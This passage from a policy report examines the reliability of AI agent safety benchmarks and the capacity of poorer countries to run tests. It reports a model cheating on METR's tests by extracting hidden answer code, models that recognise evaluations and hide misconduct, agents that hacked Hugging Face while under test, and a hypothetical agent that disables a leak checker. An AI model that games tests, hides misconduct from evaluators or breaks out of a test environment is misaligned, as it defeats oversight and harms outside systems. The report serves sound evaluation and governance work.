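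The original study is narrower. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined questions from six benchmarks, with 59% coming from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers first checked an AI model's labels against those of experts on 597 questions. They then had the model label every question with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for advanced AI tells developers to assess. The study found no questions on the three capabilities and only five on autonomy.

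All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and none tests agents. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct connection to safety. Their finding of zero coverage therefore applies only to these popular exams. Other tests do cover some of the missing capabilities. RE-Bench, which the UN Panel cites, measures skill at AI research. A multiple-choice exam would also be an odd way to measure whether an agent evades oversight, since the exam has no overseer for the agent to evade.

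The study can still help rebut a company that offers good exam results as evidence of safety. Prandi and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability, a problem known as "safetywashing". But governments should not use the study as proof that agent benchmarks ignore loss of control.

### Graders who agree and are wrong

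Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, focuses on reliability. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 included no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance.

The correction matters because graders can agree often without grading well. Two graders who each pass 95% of runs at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A common measure for two graders, Cohen's kappa, removes this baseline:

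kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 91% of runs, kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Such graders are almost useless, although "91% agreement" would look impressive. In one study that Caban cites, a program that searched answers for certain words had a kappa of 0.049 with human graders, while the humans had a kappa of 0.835 with each other.

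The 26 papers do not necessarily show carelessness. Some score agents with a fixed rule, such as whether a database has the right entries afterwards, so there is no second grader who could disagree. Five of the 55 papers involved no grading at all. Caban chose his sample to cover different kinds of failure, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

A fixed rule can give consistent results and still be wrong, like the scoring program that misses a scanned bank statement, and no measure of agreement will expose the mistake. As a precaution, *LPS-Bench* had two people judge 216 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts.

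The tasks can also be faulty. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, probably because the correct outcome of many tasks was to change nothing. On a safety test, the weak agent in the table above would benefit from this fault. Agents' success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model simulated the customer.

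Caban argues that such errors multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the graders 75%, the whole test preserves only 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The model is a helpful way to think about how weak steps combine, but Caban calls it heuristic, and he could not calculate the total for any of the benchmarks he examined because none had a usable figure for the graders.

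### Why shared rules matter

Even a sound test can give very different results if testers apply different rules. Two cases from 2026 show how large the differences can be. Both involve capability tests, so neither establishes whether a model is safe.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

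| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the interval became so wide that it excludes almost nothing. The rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of Opus.

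METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That was reasonable for an experienced tester, but a government that received only one of the numbers would not have known that it needed other evidence.

The second case concerns the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

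Those two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. At the low setting, the scores were further apart, at 17.5% and 98.0%.

OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the adapter, and says that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its maker's tools. Both results are useful as long as they are kept separate.

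A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but leaves more than a third of the test unsolved.

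A safety benchmark for agents would face the same two problems. An agent could cheat, for instance by finding the program that checks for leaks and switching it off. The result could also depend on the harness. If the harness keeps only the agent's own notes, the office agent might forget the rule about bank details after fifty emails, while another harness would preserve the rule.

### What ten runs can show

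Chance is a separate problem, and it can be a large one, as a test of hacking ability shows. UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent works through many steps to reach a goal such as finding protected data. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version did so in 6 of 10.

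It is tempting to conclude that the model became twice as good. To see how much ten attempts can establish, one can calculate a 95% interval, which is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, the Wilson formula works well:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the early version, *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10. The middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.356, and the distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) / 1.384 = 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For the later version, with *p* = 0.6, it runs from about 31% to 83%.

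The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate, such as 45%. If they did, chance would split the nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that the later version is better.

These data don't establish that the versions are equal either. The best estimate is an improvement of 30 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 60. Checking whether the intervals overlap is also a crude test. If one version succeeded 30 times in 100 and another 45 times, their intervals would overlap slightly, but chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 attempts, the intervals would be 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, which would leave little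 doubt about the improvement.

Testing costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts, and small samples are common. When UK AISI recently compared two cyber ranges, it tested seven models in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range. GPT-5.5 completed one of the ranges, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to say with confidence whether it is worse than the later Mythos Preview.

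Ten runs are enough for some purposes. A single success proves that a model can take over such a network, though the simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack. A government worried about attacks may not care much whether the model succeeds 30% or 60% of the time. But ten failures would prove much less, because by the same formula the true success rate could still be as high as about 28%.

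The interval also accounts only for chance. If one step of the range were broken, or the harness lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, the whole interval would be in the wrong place. An interval can also be too narrow if it treats related results as independent. *Lumen-bench* reports a rate of 11.24%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 18.5% that allows for its 2,323 pairs coming from a limited number of models that behave differently. If all the pairs were independent, the interval would be about 10% to 12.5%.

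### Worn-out and faulty tests

Even a good benchmark can become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company's model has reached the highest level that three tests can measure, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has dealt with saturation by building harder cyber tests since 2023.

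Faulty tasks matter more as scores approach the maximum. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, uses automated tests to check whether agents have fixed problems in real software. When researchers added more test cases, they found that some solutions the benchmark had accepted were wrong. Caban reports that the stricter tests changed between 24% and 41% of the leaderboard on two versions of the benchmark, Verified and Lite. A few faulty tasks can reorder many agents whose scores are close together, so these percentages do not measure the share of tasks that were faulty.

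On a benchmark of 500 tasks, one agent might solve 450 and another 465. If 20 tasks have faulty tests, those faults alone could account for the difference. The same faults would hardly have mattered earlier, when one agent solved 100 tasks and another 250. Faulty tasks therefore matter more as a benchmark saturates, because the differences between agents shrink to the size of the errors in the test.

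Saturation is also harder to interpret for a safety benchmark than for a mathematics benchmark. Perfect scores on a mathematics benchmark show that the models can do that mathematics, provided nobody leaked the answers. If every agent avoids every trap in a safety test, the agents may be safe, but the traps may also be too obvious, or the developers may have trained the agents on similar traps.

The agents may also have behaved well because of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognised the traps as tests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Agents have more opportunity than chatbots to notice a test, because they can explore their surroundings. METR was reassured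 that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious problems. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard to rank agents by a propensity score, because a drop from 10% to 1% could mean that the developer had fixed the problem or that the agent had become better at hiding it.

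### The case for benchmarks

The critics do not want to abandon benchmarks. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks are useful and can reveal vulnerabilities. Caban says that evaluations of agents are less valid than current practice assumes, but he does not call them worthless. Both want better reporting, more human checks and a closer connection to real use.

Researchers found many of the faults in this section because the tests were public. They could add test cases to SWE-bench, try the airline tasks with an agent that does nothing, and publish the results. They could not check a company's private assurance that its agent is safe in the same way. A benchmark also lets testers find a failure before it affects anyone. If the office agent sends an account number to a staged fraudster, the firm loses nothing and can repair the agent before it handles real money.

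Comparisons within a benchmark can be sound even when the absolute scores are doubtful. In *AURA-Eval*, all 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe path existed than when one did, and the 95% interval for each model's difference excluded zero. The pattern also held in 408 closely matched pairs of cases. A harness that made agents generally careless would raise both rates, so it would not easily explain this consistent gap. A developer can use this result to work on agents' ability to stop or ask for help, without knowing how often they face such cases in practice.

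Even an imprecise benchmark can show that agents have a serious problem if the results are extreme enough. The harmful success rates of 50.7% to 72.0% in *VeriHarm-Bench* would still be alarming if a tenth of the verdicts were wrong.

A low measured rate of harm deserves much less confidence than a high one. An agent can look safer than it is because the traps are easy to avoid, the grader is lenient, the agent is too incompetent to carry out the harm, it was trained on the test, or it recognises that it is being tested. Other faults make an agent look more dangerous than it is, such as a rule that counts a harmless message as a leak. A developer whose agent fails has a strong incentive to find and report those faults, but nobody has the same incentive to investigate a score that makes an agent look safe.

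The evidence best supports the first of the three possible uses of a shared benchmark, as a source for the UN Panel's reports. The panel could reasonably tell governments today that capable coding agents often complete a task and cause harm in the process, at least when the task gives them an opportunity to do so.

The evidence also supports a common reporting format, provided that it covers much more than a score. It would have to include basic details such as the harness and the number of attempts, how the testers treated cheating and failed runs, and how people checked the grading. ARC Prize's decision to publish and label both of Astra's results is a good model. Without such details, a common format would make it easier to repeat the mistake of comparing 99.9% with 7.8%.

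The evidence does not support requiring a passing score for release. A pass is the least reliable result these tests produce, even before companies start training their agents for them. Governments could still use a bad score. If an agent causes harm in half of its completed tasks, a regulator can fairly ask the developer to explain the result before the agent goes on sale.

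## Whether outsiders and poorer countries can run the tests

A regulator can ask a developer to explain a bad score only after someone outside the company has obtained one. Testers need access to the system, trained staff, money, and knowledge of the languages and frauds that the agent will encounter in use. A company can refuse access even to a well-staffed British institute. Most poor countries could not make full use of access if a company offered it.

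### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from using an ordinary customer account to working inside the company. The table shows what a tester could learn about the invented office agent at each of four levels of access.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How often the finished product leaks account numbers in staged cases | Whether the model behaved well or a filter stopped it |
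| A version with the safeguards removed | What the model does, or could do, once a fraudster gets past the filters | Whether the model recognised the test |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Signs that the model recognised the test or was misleading the tester | How the model came to behave that way |
| Training records | Whether the developer trained the agent on the test, and whether it cheated in earlier runs | How the agent will behave in a real office |

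The public interface is enough for a buyer who only wants to know how the product behaves, but testers learn little from it about why. Suppose the agent tries to email the account number to 10% of staged fraudsters, and the vendor's filter stops nine in ten of those emails. A tester using the public interface sees a leak rate of 1%. With the filter off, the tester sees 10% and learns that the firm depends almost entirely on the filter to stop these leaks, and fraudsters will try to get round it.

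Internal activations are most useful against evaluation awareness. In the earlier example, an agent that recognised many of the staged messages showed a leak rate of 4% instead of its true 10%. A tester with access to the model's internals can look for the pattern that accompanies recognition, weaken it and run the test again. If the rate rises towards 10%, the tester has learned something that extra attempts through the public interface would not have shown. The technique is still experimental, and weakening one pattern may disturb others, so a rise is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. On the need for deeper access, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues with a blunt title, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. ("Black-box" means that the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out.)

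Training records show whether the staged invoices were in the training data and how many runs ended without trouble. No test of the finished agent can settle either question.

Anyone with enough computing power can get the first three levels for an open-weight model (one that people can download), because they can remove its safeguards and read its activations without the developer's permission. The UN Panel's members rate outsiders' control over such models as medium, compared with none for proprietary models. But they rate the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none", because a fraudster can remove the safeguards as easily as a tester can. Full openness about how a model was developed remains rare.

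### Who has access now

Government institutes get access to closed models by agreement, and the dispute over Britain's access in the autumn of 2026 showed how easily politics can interrupt it. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also need the developer's consent to test anything beyond the public interface, and the developer may want a say over what they publish. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, though it said its other reports had not needed such approval.

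In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same pledge. These evaluators could see models long before release, which would have been useful this summer because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's internal tests. The value of the pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may look at and whether they can publish without permission. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

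Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require access that may include source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

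Illinois will add an audit requirement starting in 2028, but an audit may not involve much access to a model. An auditor mainly needs documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety plan, but has to run an agent to measure how often it leaks information.

The UN Panel can analyse whatever these testers publish, so their freedom to publish matters more to it than their legal status. Independent evaluators are probably its best source now. Institutes can publish summaries too, but are unlikely to send the panel the logs of an unreleased model. The Commission has the strongest power to test but must protect trade secrets, so it could share its conclusions more easily than its evidence. Embedded evaluators and Illinois's auditors could give the panel their results only if their contracts or the law let them publish. It would help if testers had at least the right to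 publish the score, the number of attempts and a description of the harness without the company's approval.

A UN body would also want to know that a published score came from the model named. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), by Zeng Yi, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and many others, suggests exploring both privacy-preserving audits and hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it ran. If these methods work, the UN could check a result without having a copy of the model. They are still only ideas to explore, so the 2027 report should not depend on them.

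### The gap between countries

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Most governments in rich countries don't have enough technical staff to keep up with the technology, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%.

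Besides testing frontier models before release, countries need to test AI systems where they are used. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context. A finance ministry that could never examine a new model's internals might still test the office agent its banks have bought. It would need only a customer account, a few hundred staged messages and several trained people.

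High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Development Report 2026 that Gill cited at the Bridgetown summit (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, describes them as teams that respond to AI incidents. Gill was talking about cybersecurity breaches, so they are more likely to be computer security teams, and the figures don't count people who can test AI.

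There are only about three or four times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, so the number of countries explains little of an 83-fold difference. The figures leave out middle-income countries, where most people in the developing world live. These figures matter for testing mainly because somebody has to record what agents do after release. If an agent leaks account numbers in a country without a response team, the leak may never enter a database, and nobody can compare benchmark results with what agents actually do there.

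The broader World Internet Conference study rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. For each indicator, its contributors checked a list of yes-or-no conditions and gave the country one of five grades, from S at the top to D. They describe the top two grades, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area or indicator | Result in the 24 countries |
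|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% of grades were S or A |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% of grades were S or A |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% of grades were S or A |
| Adversarial testing and evaluation of whole systems | Fewer than 40% of countries had S or A |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 countries had S or A |
| Controls on risk, permissions and deployment | 5 countries had S or A |

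Governments have evidently found it easier to set up committees and write standards than to build the capacity to test. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) scored similarly overall, but the poorer group was weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Three countries are too few to represent the developing world, and India is not typical of it.

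The contributors do not want readers to treat the grades as a ranking or apply them to other countries. This caution is justified, because the grade for adversarial testing depends partly on whether "domestic institutions" have published results, and the evidence can include a company's own reports. A country with one active AI developer could therefore do well even if its government could not test anything. A government that tests in secret would get no credit. The study also comes from an organisation based in China, one of the countries graded, and Zeng leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

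The sample probably overstates how prepared the world is. More than half of its countries are rich, and the contributors chose countries partly based on the availability of public information. Only about a third of the grades for technical safety and evaluation were high in this group, so the share across all 193 UN members is likely to be lower.

### Why a translated test is not the same test

A poorer country could borrow a benchmark and translate it, but a translation can change what the test measures. In medicine, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Patients have also been told, through such translations, that they had received "intravenous insecticides" instead of antibiotics. If a mistake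 like that got into a safety test, an agent would be right to raise the alarm but would be marked wrong, because the answer key was written for the English version.

A correct translation can also mislead. Suppose the office agent leaks information to 4% of the staged fraudsters in English and 3% in Tigrinya, so it looks slightly safer in Tigrinya. Tigrinya speakers then rewrite the messages as a local fraudster would, and the rate rises to 9%. The agent had leaked less in the first Tigrinya version because the stilted translation made the fraudsters easier to spot.

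The crimes that a test needs to cover may differ between countries. The UN Panel's members point out that a scam in East Africa might use mobile money platforms and local languages. A test built around invoices and bank account numbers would miss it, even if the test were translated well into Kiswahili.

Even the harness's token limit can put some languages at a disadvantage, because they need more tokens than others for the same sentence. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens can do only about as much work in it as an English-language agent limited to 830,000. To make the two tests comparable, the tester would have to raise the limit and pay for the extra tokens.

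The panel's members write that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable training data than in English, and that protections against misuse may not fit local habits. They give no rates. The two studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and one concerns medical translation, so the size of the gap in current agents is uncertain. English may not always be the safer language, as the Farsi results in the Network's joint exercise showed.

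An agent's English score is therefore weak evidence about its safety in Tigrinya or Kiswahili. No institute will write tests in all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, but the panel's members cite an estimate that over 1,000 have the social and digital foundations to be properly included in AI systems. A sensible common benchmark would keep a small core of equivalent tasks in every language for comparison. Local speakers would write the rest, and testers would report the two scores separately.

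### When the test causes the harm

OpenAI's agents were under evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so the test led to the damage. There were other such events in 2026. Gill told Goldberg that the idea for the Bridgetown summit came from concern about several incidents in which models had hacked websites. In its press release on the breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a local failure could spread across national borders, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

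This complicates the case for having more countries test. If one of the best-funded AI companies overlooked basic precautions, a new institute with a dozen employees could too. Before it tests a capable agent, it needs an environment isolated from other people's systems, staff who watch the runs, a reliable way to stop them, and a plan for telling outsiders if something goes wrong. A failure would be worst in places with the fewest response teams.

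Isolating the test makes its result less valid, because a sealed office with no real suppliers or working internet gives the agent more clues that it is being tested. Better simulations reduce this problem but are expensive, so small institutes would gain most from sharing them.

It makes sense to divide the tests by how dangerous they are. Many institutes could test for leaks and fraud with simulated email and payment tools, though they would still need a secure setting. Tests of hacking ability, especially with safeguards removed, belong in a few secure facilities, which could invite staff from other countries to help design the tasks and watch the runs. Someone would also have to pay for accidents. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.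 An agreement on shared testing should also say who pays for the damage if an agent escapes from an institute's test.

### Institutes, secondments and a network of 27 centres

Gill wants every nation to have a minimum safety infrastructure, whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI. He cited Singapore's institute as a model, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. The institute tests for risks such as data leaks and fraud, and checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English. However, Singapore is a rich city-state, and most low-income countries could not easily copy its institute.

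Regional institutes are more realistic. The UN Panel's members suggest both regional and national institutes, as well as technical secondments for regulators. Several East African countries could share an institute whose staff know Kiswahili and understand mobile money fraud, and it could afford specialists whom none of the countries would employ alone. The countries would still have to agree on what counts as harm, and a government that lost an argument might stop funding the institute.

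A secondment is cheaper, and it addresses a lack of skill better than a lack of access. A regulator could spend a year at an established institute and return able to judge a test report, even without a laboratory at home. But one returning official cannot run a testing programme, and a company may soon offer that person a much better salary. The host may also keep visitors away from unreleased models.

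Gill's proposal to certify independent auditors, with minimum testing standards similar to those in accounting, could also help countries that will never have an institute. A local auditor could test the agents that local firms buy. These ideas face less political resistance than a UN test. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told the same conference in Singapore that cybersecurity could not be handed to international institutions, but he urged countries to strengthen their own defences.

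The UN already supports a network for AI capacity-building. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). WAM reports that the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by the Bridgetown summit. These centres are not necessarily testing laboratories, and their number does not show how many people they have trained. In the near term, the network could probably contribute most by recruiting local speakers to write and check test items, which takes little computing power and no access to a model's internals.

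### Computing power and money

Pooled computing would help less with testing than its prominence suggests. The Network's cybersecurity trial used almost 3 billion tokens per model. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a test of that size would cost about $15,000 per model. That is a serious expense for a small institute that tests many models in many languages, but qualified staff would soon cost more. A shared pool of processors would matter most for open-weight models, because a region could then run them itself and examine their activations. Berliner Zeitung notes that such pools are still only a proposal.

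The panel's second thematic brief, on building AI capacity, suggests that scarce money might go first to data and the rules for managing it. These have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The brief is about building useful AI, but the point also applies to testing, since an institute can use a good set of local fraud messages on one agent after another, provided it keeps some of them private.

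António Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In a February speech printed by the Daily Tribune (2026), he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Divided equally among the 134 countries in the developing countries' bloc, that would be about $22 million each. If 5% went to testing, each country would get about $1.1 million, which might support a small team for a few years. The same 5% would give each of five regional institutes $30 million. Regional institutes therefore seem more practical, especially since there are few experienced testers to hire.

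The source of the money also matters. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's approach to AI relies on private investment and may deepen poorer countries' dependence on large technology firms. He is writing about AI infrastructure generally, but his argument applies especially to testing, because an institute that runs on free computing credits from a developer has a reason to be gentle with that developer's agents. The panel's members recognise the danger of dependence, and their second brief points countries towards open models and local data. But it also mentions rented computing power, which many countries would have to get from the same few firms. A fund could reduce this conflict of interest by paying for salaries, test data and computing time without letting donors choose which models to test.

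The fund does not yet have the money. The hosts' declaration at Bridgetown contained no firm financial commitments or donor names, according to Berliner Zeitung. Governments will have further chances to pledge in 2027, at the Global Dialogue in May, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.
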